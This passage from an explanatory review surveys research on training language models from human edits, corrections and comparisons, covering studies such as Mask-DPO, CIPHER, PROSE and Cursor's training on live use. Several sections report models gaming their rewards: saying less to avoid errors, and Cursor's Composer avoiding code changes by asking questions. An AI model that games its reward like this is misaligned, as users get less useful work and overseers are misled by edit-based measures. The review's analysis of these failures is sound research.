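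Extra pairs from the same answers apparently added little. Where the edit falls may matter more, since the AI judge rated the model trained only on first repairs well below the one trained on repairs from anywhere in an answer. First repairs were probably mostly near the beginning of an answer, so the model learned less from them about the rest.

Annotation time doesn't explain the result either. Marking both answers as well as choosing between them took only 9% longer than choosing alone, so the time needed for 100 marked pairs would produce about 109 comparisons. Each marked pair also yields about nine single steps for training. The paper calculates that marking is more than nine times as fast per training pair, but cautions against simply counting pairs.

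### What else differed between the conditions

The model did the rewriting, so the experiment tests marks and reasons more than human editing. CH-Wang and colleagues chose this approach partly because editing AI writing directly, as experts did for Chakrabarty and colleagues in 2025, often takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale. This approach may also make learning easier, because the model can already produce the kind of text it is learning from.

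The models also had different starting points. Those trained on edit pairs had first gone through SFT on the final rewritten answers, while the comparison model started from plain Llama. SFT alone didn't raise the rating, but it may have made the later training on edit pairs more effective. Berger and colleagues got their best translation results from SFT followed by preference training. A fairer test would have put the comparison model through the same SFT first.

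Each kind of data was also trained with whichever of four losses worked best on separate test questions, which was DPO for comparisons and APO-down for edit pairs. This is a reasonable way to show each at its best, but it means the gap isn't due to the data alone. With plain DPO, training on single steps sometimes failed completely. A developer who added edit pairs to an existing DPO system without changing the loss could end up with a worse model.

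The task was also poorly suited to comparisons. The answers were long, and annotators agreed only moderately on which was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Comparing short emails would be quicker and perhaps more consistent. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a leading model would gain as much from rewriting its own answers.

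### Is it because the two texts are alike?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues based their advice to collect closely matched pairs on a 2024 experiment that used no human feedback. They made four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set with five methods.

The table shows the largest gain for each set, in percentage points. MixEval-Hard consists of questions with known answers, and the researchers used its June and August 2024 versions. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge chooses between answers, with an adjustment for length.

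| Winner and loser | Characters changed | MixEval-Hard, June | MixEval-Hard, August | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer, and the original | 1,108 | 7.65 | 5.95 | 5.08 |
| Two of Llama's answers, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | 1,258 | 4.65 | 5.35 | 7.63 |
| Two answers by other models, ranked by an AI judge | 1,203 | 2.70 | 4.80 | 2.94 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer, and Llama's | 1,607 | 2.45 | 5.05 | 6.99 |

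The last row is a control, because GPT-4-turbo's revisions might help simply because it writes better than Llama. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the winners from scratch, training on the pairs with DPO lowered the June score by 5 points. The gains in that row come from SFT, which ignores the losers. So a stronger writer isn't enough, and it helps if the winner stays close to the loser.

Closeness is probably just part of the explanation, though. The revisions were only slightly closer to the drafts than two of Llama's own answers were to each other, so they may have done better than those comparisons because GPT-4-turbo writes better. The results make most sense if a good revision needs a capable reviser who changes little.

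The lead also depends on the training method. With plain DPO, the revisions raised the June score by 0.55 points and the comparisons of Llama's own answers raised it by 4.00. Of the five methods, only APO-zero gave the revisions a better top score than those comparisons. (Each top score is the best of 18 checkpoints, which flatters erratic training, but the revisions also had the highest average when each set was paired with its best method.)

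Models trained on comparisons scored higher on AlpacaEval. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues put more weight on MixEval-Hard because it has known answers and was practical to run on every checkpoint. That makes sense for factual questions, but questions of taste, such as how to write to a friend, have no answer key, so the preferences of AlpacaEval's judge may be the more relevant measure for them.

Meta reportedly used human revisions in developing its Llama 3.1 models, apparently to make the preferred response much better rather than to keep the two responses similar. This suggests that a large developer found human edits useful enough to collect, but it doesn't show how they compare with ordinary pairwise preferences.

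### Adding marks to the same pairs

A cleaner way to test whether it helps to know where a fault lies is to keep the pairs fixed and change only which sentences count in training. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for factual errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several answers to each question, and another model, ANAH-v2, labelled every sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the winner, and the one with the smallest share became the loser.

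Ordinary DPO makes the whole winner more likely, including any false sentences in it. Mask-DPO replaces the winner's score $s(y_w)$ with

$$\beta \sum_{i\,:\,\text{true}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it. For the loser, it counts only the false sentences. A true sentence in a bad answer therefore no longer counts against the model.

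Before training, 49% of the model's sentences were true. DPO raised this to 68%, and the masked version raised it to 78%. ANAH-v2 did both the labelling and the grading, which probably exaggerates the benefit. On FActScore, a separate measure of the share of correct facts, the model scored 19.4% before training, 23.4% with DPO and 25.6% with the masked version. The marks helped on both measures, but the gain over DPO was 10 percentage points on the first and 2.2 on the second.

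In 2023, Wu and colleagues used fine-grained human feedback to give a model several reward signals for different parts of a response. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that their own highlights could provide such signals too.

### Human corrections of image descriptions

Yu and colleagues had people write the corrections. They trained Muffin, whose language component has 13 billion parameters, on the roughly 1,400 corrected texts. Human annotators then checked its answers to 146 test prompts.

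| | Answers with any false statement | Answers with a false statement about an object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| After fine-tuning on VQAv2 | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| After training on the corrections as well | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% covers only false statements about objects. For all false statements, the reduction was 26%, and half of it came from VQAv2, a public set of human-labelled questions and answers about images. The corrections seem to account for the other half and all of the improvement on objects.

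Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 human comparisons from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. The model trained on 200 corrections made false statements about as often as the model trained on these comparisons. If that roughly tenfold difference held in general, each correction could take up to ten times as long as a comparison without increasing the total annotation time.

This conclusion may not hold, because the two datasets came from different projects. They used different annotators and prompts, and probably answers from different models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that a model learned more from comparisons of its own answers than from comparisons of other models' answers, so the borrowed comparisons may have been at a disadvantage. The paper also doesn't compare how long each dataset took to produce.

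### Fewer errors by saying less

A model can also avoid false statements by making fewer statements of any kind. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Saying Less* when they trained an image-description model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on fresh samples of its own output with one reward for each whole description. The average number of separate facts in its detailed descriptions fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with one common algorithm, GRPO, and to 24.3 with another, DAPO. The descriptions became more accurate but less informative.

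This happened partly because a single false claim lowered the reward for everything else in the description. Long and colleagues fixed it by rewarding each part of a sentence separately and penalizing parts that mentioned no checkable object. They used 5,000 images, each labeled with which of 160 kinds of object it contained. With these changes, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and the share of visible objects that the model mentioned rose from 50.5% to 69.6%.

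Yu and colleagues' model may not have had this problem. It was trained on a fixed set of corrections, not fresh samples, and its score for informativeness rose from 33.4 to 40.0. On another benchmark, its score for conversation rose, but its scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell. In Long and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO on a fixed set of pairs improved a measure that combined accuracy with coverage, so preference training doesn't always lead models to say less.

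In Gu and colleagues' experiments on biographies, masked training cut the average number of false facts from 31.6 to 15.2, but it also cut the number of true ones from 16.8 to 12.2.

Edits could teach the same habit. If the woman keeps deleting wrong days without replacing them, a model might learn to write emails that don't mention a day. Anyone who trains on edits should therefore measure how much information the model's output still contains, as well as how often it is wrong.

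### Simulated feedback in equal amounts

Experiments with people rarely change only the kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) had much tighter control because all its feedback was simulated. It used ten control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or merging a car into traffic, each with a known true reward. For each task, a program generated 10,000 items of each of six kinds of feedback, including comparisons and corrections.

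A program compared two short stretches of behaviour and picked the one with the higher true reward. For corrections, an expert program started from the same situation as the original behaviour and did better. Both kinds of feedback then trained a reward model through the Bradley–Terry loss, so each correction served as an edit pair.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Scores for typical situations and comparisons between such situations usually did best overall. Reward models trained on corrections tracked the true reward less closely than those trained on comparisons, but how closely a model tracked it predicted little about performance, and some agents did well with a reward that barely resembled the true one.

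This weakens the assumption that comparisons are the best default, but it doesn't show that human edits are better. The corrections came from a simulated expert that always improved the behaviour and had no incentive to stay close to the original, so they were more like rewrites from scratch than edits. Metz and colleagues also equalized the number of items, not the time a person would need to produce them.

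A formal result from 2026 seems to favour comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a person scores behaviour by a weighted total of its features. If the person corrects behaviour $y$ to $y'$, the weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\phi(y') - \phi(y)\big) \geq 0$$

where $\phi$ lists the features. A comparison gives an inequality of the same form. The paper proves that comparisons leave strictly fewer possible weights than corrections do, because they can involve any two behaviours, while a correction has to start from the same situation as the original.

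Language models rarely benefit from this advantage because annotators usually compare two outputs for the same prompt, just as an edit and its draft share a prompt. To get the advantage, a developer would have to ask annotators to compare outputs for different prompts, such as an email to Sam and a poem about autumn, and few people could sensibly say which is better. The proof also concerns what all possible comparisons together could reveal, but a developer with a limited budget can collect only a few.

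### Reusing translators' edits

After Berger and colleagues argued that post-edits are preferences, other researchers reused translation edits as training pairs. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 such pairs, 100 in each of eight languages, including some from the DivEMT experiment. They tested the model on general conversation, summaries and instructions, but not on translation.

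GPT-4-Turbo scored the models' conversation in seven languages out of 10. Plain DPO barely changed the average score, from 7.03 to 7.09, while the researchers' own loss raised it to 7.40. That gain was uneven, with the score rising from 6.55 to 7.62 in Chinese but falling from 7.43 to 7.07 in German.

It is hard to tell why Pokharel and colleagues' loss did better. It adds the ratio $\log \pi(y_w)/\log \pi(y_l)$, which they describe as growing when the model favours the edited text. But log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio as written shrinks when the edited text becomes more likely. The pairs also needed more checking, because in one of the paper's two examples the edited version is identical to the draft and so shows no preference. They didn't train on ordinary comparisons, so the experiment shows only that a small set of post-edits can be useful outside translation.

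In *LocQE*, Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) used post-edits to train a program that scores translations. Their data came from the translation company LILT and included user interfaces and technical documentation. They turned each edit into a pair, the draft and the edited version, and also into a score for how similar the two were. A wrong number barely lowers a plain similarity score, so they deducted 20 points if the editor had to fix a number, a web address or something that should have stayed untranslated. A similar deduction would help with the wrong day in the email to Sam.

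| Training data | Prefers the edited version to the draft | Correlation with professionals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | 53.1% | 0.107 |
| 15,000 edit pairs | 66.9% | 0.044 |
| 15,000 scores | 51.1% | 0.145 |
| 5,000 edit pairs and 10,000 scores | 59.6% | 0.135 |

Training on the pairs improved the program's ability to tell an edited version from its draft, but made it worse at comparing translations of different sentences. The program gave nearly all translations scores within a narrow range, which training on pairs alone does not prevent. Adding the scores to the training fixed most of this problem and kept about half of the gain from the pairs.

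Hämmerl and colleagues also ran a blind check that can reveal needless edits. German-speaking language technology specialists scored drafts and edited versions of English-to-German translations. The human-edited version scored higher in 61% of cases, lower in 14%, and the same in 25%. If these figures are typical, a label that marks the edited version as preferred is unsupported or wrong for 39% of pairs.

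### When the editor knows more than the model

A model can learn the wrong thing from a correct edit. Suppose the woman adds "at the Lebanese place on Mill Street", which she never mentioned to the model. The addition improves the email, but a model trained on the edited version may learn to make up details like this.

*Actionable Feedback* examines this problem in medicine, where doctors edit notes that a model drafts from recorded conversations with patients. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes from 30,000 visits contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may add something they noticed during an examination but didn't say aloud.

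Those notes are private, so the researchers built a similar dataset from public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of summaries that clinicians had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these simulated edits and found all of them reasonable.

Training on the full edited summaries made the models write more like the clinicians, but also led them to make more claims that the records didn't support. The researchers then undid the edits that relied on outside information or reflected one clinician's habits, and trained on what remained. This kept much of the improvement and mostly avoided the increase in unsupported claims.

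Comparisons carry less of this risk because the model writes both texts from the same input, and the annotator can't add a fact that neither text contains. Some risk remains because an annotator may still prefer an email with an invented restaurant to one without.

### What each experiment supports

| Study | Who edited | What was equal | Who judged | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
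| CH-Wang and colleagues | The model, guided by people's marks and reasons | Number of pairs in most conditions; nearly equal time | Four people and an AI judge | On long answers, marks and reasons are worth collecting alongside comparisons |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Prompts and number of pairs | Known answers and an AI judge | Close revisions by a strong writer can beat comparisons, with a suitable loss |
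| Gu and colleagues | Nobody; a model marked false sentences | The pairs themselves | Two automatic fact-checkers | Knowing which sentences are false improves on a bare preference |
| Yu and colleagues | People | Base model, but not the source of the data | People, for false statements | Human corrections reduce factual errors, perhaps with far fewer examples than comparisons need |
| Long and colleagues | Nobody; labels listed the objects in each image | Base model and labels | Object labels and AI judges | Error rates can improve because a model says less |
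| Metz and colleagues | An expert program | Number of items | The known true reward | Comparisons aren't always the best feedback, at least in simulated control tasks |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Human post-editors | Base model and pairs across losses | Mainly AI judges | Translation edits can help with other tasks, but the loss matters |
| Hämmerl and colleagues | Human post-editors | Total number of training items | Post-edits and professional translators | Edit pairs work better with a measure of absolute quality |
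| *Actionable Feedback* | GPT-5.5, imitating clinicians | Drafts, before and after filtering | Measures of likeness to clinicians' summaries and support in the records | Developers should remove edits that rely on facts the model never had |

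## Inferring general preferences from particular edits

A program that writes someone's emails has to learn from an edit to one email how to write the next one better, even though the next may go to a different person about a different matter. Suppose a user changes "Dear Mr. Okafor" to "Hi Sam". She may like short emails or an informal tone, or she may know Sam. All three explanations fit the edit, but they imply different greetings for a stranger.

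### Telling the readings apart

Her next draft, to a plumber she has never met, reads "Dear Mr. Novak, I am writing to inform you that the boiler is leaking." If she likes short emails, she might cut this to "Dear Mr. Novak, The boiler is leaking." If she likes an informal tone with everyone, she might write "Hi there, just letting you know that the boiler is leaking." If she wrote "Hi Sam" only because Sam is a friend, she will probably leave the draft as it is. Her response to a draft in a different context can therefore help distinguish between explanations that fit her first edit equally well.

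An untouched draft is weaker evidence, since she may have disliked it and sent it anyway. Suppose the three readings are equally likely at first, and she edits only half of the drafts she would like to change. After $n$ untouched drafts to strangers, the probability that she was informal only because she knows Sam is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2 \times 0.5^n}$$

which is 50% after one draft and 80% after three.

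A comparison can also separate the readings if the program chooses the two texts well. It could offer her a long, chatty email to the plumber and a short, formal one. If she picks the chatty one, she likes informality everywhere. If she picks the formal one, a second comparison, between a long formal email and a short formal one, separates the two remaining readings. One comparison can't distinguish all three, because choosing among three equally likely readings takes 1.58 bits and a comparison gives at most 1. The program also needs a list of readings before it can construct these pairs, and her first edit suggests that list.

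### Writing the preference down

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turned this problem into a test called PRELUDE and proposed an algorithm for it called CIPHER. CIPHER doesn't retrain the language model. It keeps written notes on what the user seems to like, and works in rounds:

1. The user makes a request, and the program finds the most similar past requests, along with the preference it stored for each.
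2. The language model merges those preferences into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
3. The user edits the draft, and the program records the edit distance as the cost of the round.
4. If the edit is large, the model compares the two versions and writes down the preference that best explains the change. If the edit is tiny or absent, the program keeps the description it has just used.
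5. The program stores the result with the request.

Step 4 treats small edits differently because a model given two nearly identical texts tends to infer that the user has no preferences, when the edits may be small because the description worked. However, this rule counts an untouched draft as a success even if the user did not read it closely.

CIPHER stores each preference with its context, so it can take into account that Sam is a friend. It retrieves "informal" for emails to friends but not for the one to the plumber, as long as its measure of similarity distinguishes them. Keeping written notes also takes less computation than retraining a model for each user, and the user can read and correct the notes.

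The test's two tasks were summarizing articles from five kinds of source and writing emails from four kinds of notes. Each kind of source or notes had its own hidden preferences. For example, summaries of news articles had to suit young children, and summaries of movie reviews had to be in question-and-answer form. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the table gives the total edit distance in tokens, averaged over three runs.

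| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt, as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five similar past requests | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

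CIPHER reduced editing by 32% on summaries and 68% on emails. An average email needed about 50 tokens of editing, compared with 156 without learning and 9 when the model was given the true preferences. The paper's figure of 73% for emails comes from a version with a different similarity measure.

On summaries, applying a single general preference everywhere, such as "write for children" learned from one news article, created more work for the user than learning no preference. Most of CIPHER's failures on summaries came in step 4, when the model misread the reason for an edit. It often missed that the user wanted brief text.

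GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the user, which may have made the user's edits unusually easy to interpret. Misra and colleagues later adapted the same two tasks for their own simulated editors. Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people. Seven judges preferred CIPHER's summaries to those written from past examples in 73% of 15 pairs. Three other people edited summaries to fit a stated preference and left 60% of CIPHER's unedited, compared with 77% of those written from the true preferences. But these people were applying preferences that the researchers had given them.

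### Checking a guess against other texts

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found several weaknesses in PRELUDE, building on criticisms in an earlier paper, *PREDICT* (2024). Some of the hidden preferences, such as "clear", describe what a model does anyway. A draft that the simulated user accepts incurs no penalty, so a passable draft scores as well as an excellent one. Edit distance was also only loosely related to the accuracy of the inferred preferences, with a correlation of −0.43, where −1 would be perfect. Two drafts written from the same description of the user's preferences could need very different amounts of editing.

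In their replacement test, PLUME, the simulated user writes each text from scratch, so the program learns from demonstrations instead of edits. Their algorithm, PROSE, adds two steps to CIPHER. First, it writes a new text from its inferred description, compares it with the user's text, and revises the description, up to five times. Then it splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that the user's earlier texts don't support. This second step tests an interpretation against a different text, as the email to the plumber did.

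CIPHER scored 40 and PROSE scored 73 on a scale where 0 is a model that has no information about the user and 100 is one that has the user's true preferences. Better prompts account for most of that gap, since CIPHER's method with PROSE's prompts scored 61. Checking the inferred preferences against earlier texts added less than 2 points, partly because the ones it removed were mostly harmless.

Putting the user's past texts directly in the prompt scored 84, higher than PROSE, and combining the two scored 88. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models tested, PROSE scored slightly higher than past texts alone. PROSE's written description also takes up about a tenth as much of the prompt, and a user can correct it. Sixteen people who compared outputs preferred the combined method to past texts alone 69% of the time, though those outputs still imitated a simulated user.

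### When real people do the editing

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. The user had to adapt summaries of Wikipedia articles for an audience such as children watching television or busy managers. The study compared three programs: one that learned nothing, one that put the last five edits in its prompt as examples, and one that kept a running list of inferred preferences.

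After a single edit from the simulated user, both learning programs did better than the one that learned nothing, but they did not improve further. With people, the program that used examples did not improve significantly across ten summaries. Drafts from the program with the running list needed less editing by the end, but only eight people used it, and all of them appeared to have just cut sentences without rewording much. Gröner and Chiou suspect that its longer loading times had driven away the more careful participants. They conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

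People's edits were harder to learn from than the simulated user's. Their edited summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated user. The program with the running list correctly recorded that one user "shortened the summary significantly", but not by how much, and its later summaries weren't any shorter. The study was small, and its algorithms were simpler than CIPHER, which also looks for similar past requests. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the large reductions in editing seen in simulations will carry over to people.

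Edits made for personal style can also include factual corrections. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until the drafts sounded like them. The participants had supplied the details for the drafts, yet they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", and a program that inferred a style preference from that change would be wrong.

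*DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that drafts emails for coordinating with other people, deals with this by using a language model to identify which edits concern format and style. The system learns about style only from those edits. It records each change with its circumstances, for example that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," when first contacting Jack about available dates.

Sorting doesn't remove the draft's influence. The edited texts that Baumler and colleagues collected were closer in style, by an automatic measure, to other participants' edited texts than to the same person's unaided writing. A program that drafts text for someone and builds a profile of them from the edited versions will therefore partly learn its own style. The measure may exaggerate the problem, since people did different tasks with and without a draft, and they felt that both kinds of text represented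 them equally well.

### Requests for a rewrite

In a chat, people often ask for changes instead of editing the text themselves. A user might reply "shorter, and it's Thursday", and the model would produce the new version. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Meta, classified messages from a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of user messages repeated a request with some feedback or clarification, and just over 1% expressed satisfaction.

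They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its answers in line with such messages, then used DPO to train the model on pairs of original and revised answers. An AI judge, taking each user's history into account, compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
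| Revisions guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |

About 70% of the gain therefore came from generating new answers and filtering them, without the feedback. The filter discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. In a separate comparison, the feedback improved the model by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. Some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests. So in this experiment, learning from users' requests still depended on using a reward model to select among them.

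People leave many complaints out of their messages. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with AI models and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. Three leading models from early 2026 tried to infer the notes from the conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means partial overlap, their guesses averaged 2.9 for people's reasons and 2.5 for their reactions.

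A small model trained on revisions guided by the private notes scored 48.1 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 43.6 for one trained on revisions guided by messages. The notes also supplied more than twice as many training cases, so part of the improvement may come from having more data. Either way, asking people for their reasons helped, and models are still poor at guessing those reasons.

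### Suggested code and professional documents

Programmers accept, change and delete code suggested by a model, and AI developers train on the results. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the change doesn't affect Business and Enterprise customers. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* lists outputs "accepted or modified by the user" among the data. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised the acceptance rate for suggestions in internal tests.

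Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model has to learn when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest. For example, if the reward is 3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion, then a suggestion is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, the threshold Cursor describes.

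Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that edits code by itself, on data from live use. The company ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to daily.dev. Daily Dose of Data Science describes a randomized test in which this training produced small gains among real users at work. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

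During training, part of Composer's reward depended on the changes it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor explains that the model learned to avoid risky changes by asking the user clarifying questions instead. The rate at which it changed code would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and altered the reward. An email program trained only to minimize edits could likewise learn to say less.

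*Actionable Feedback* removed edits to hospital summaries that added facts the model couldn't have known, but removing such edits can also discard evidence of a general preference. When the woman adds "at the Lebanese place on Mill Street", a program could learn that she likes to say where lunch is, and ask her for the place next time.

### Drafts that leave no edit

A log of edits leaves out the drafts that people throw away, so a worse model can look better. Suppose five of the woman's drafts need 2 changes each and five harder ones need 14. She makes all the changes, an average of 8 per draft. A new version of the model does worse on the harder emails, which would now need 25 changes each, so she discards those drafts and writes the emails herself. The log now contains only the five easy drafts, and the average falls to 2.

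A developer can avoid this by recording discarded drafts and counting each as a large edit, measured, for example, by the length of the text the user wrote instead. The program must still detect that an email written from scratch replaced a particular draft.

The log also leaves out people who don't edit. After Baumler and colleagues' experiment, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft than write alone when personal style matters, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the draft unedited. Those who preferred to write alone cared more about originality. If they stop using the program, it can't learn from their edits that its drafts are unoriginal. Copilot's training data likewise excludes business customers and anyone who opts out, and both groups may write different code from everyone else.

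People who edit a lot can also dominate the data. With equal amounts of data, the Meta researchers got better results from 1,268 users than from ten. A developer who wants to learn general preferences should therefore limit how much each person contributes. The developer could also ask a random sample of users, including those who never edit, to make a few comparisons. For a program that serves only the woman, her edits are the right ones to use, however unusual her taste.

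### When fewer edits mean less checking

PRELUDE counts a program as successful if people edit its drafts less, and the developers of Copilot and Composer report similar measures. But people also edit less when they stop checking. Suppose the woman's drafts contain 20 flaws one month and she fixes 10 of them. The next month she fixes only 5. The drafts may now contain only 10 flaws, or they may still contain 20 and she is catching fewer of them. Her emails go out with 5 flaws in the first case and 15 in the second.

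Gröner and Chiou point out that an unedited summary could reflect either a good draft or a lazy user, which is a serious objection to using edit counts alone. They excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged because they assumed it always needed work. Among those who remained, the correlation between how suitable people rated a draft and how much they edited it was only −0.32.

A control group would help. The program could keep using the old model for a random tenth of the drafts, without telling the user which ones. If she also edits the old model's drafts less than she used to, her habits have changed. Gröner and Chiou used a program that learned nothing as a similar control, and people didn't edit its summaries any less toward the end of the half-hour session. That suggests fatigue didn't reduce editing in that group, though months of daily use could have a different effect.

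The control can't detect flaws that have become harder to see. If the new model writes more fluently, she may miss its mistakes while still catching the old model's. Someone therefore also has to count the flaws in what she actually sent. For an email, she could reread a small random sample a few days later, with her calendar open. For a medical note, a second clinician could check it against the recording. Together, the two measurements can separate the main explanations:

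| Edits to the old model's drafts | Edits to the new model's drafts | Flaws left in finished texts from the new model | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Fewer | No more than before | The drafts have improved |
| Fewer | Fewer, by a similar amount | More | The user checks less |
| Same as before | Fewer | More | The new model's flaws are harder to notice |

A developer can also plant known errors and count how many the user catches, as long as the program removes the rest before the draft is sent. This measures attention directly, but people who discover the planted errors may start to distrust the drafts or check them more carefully than usual.
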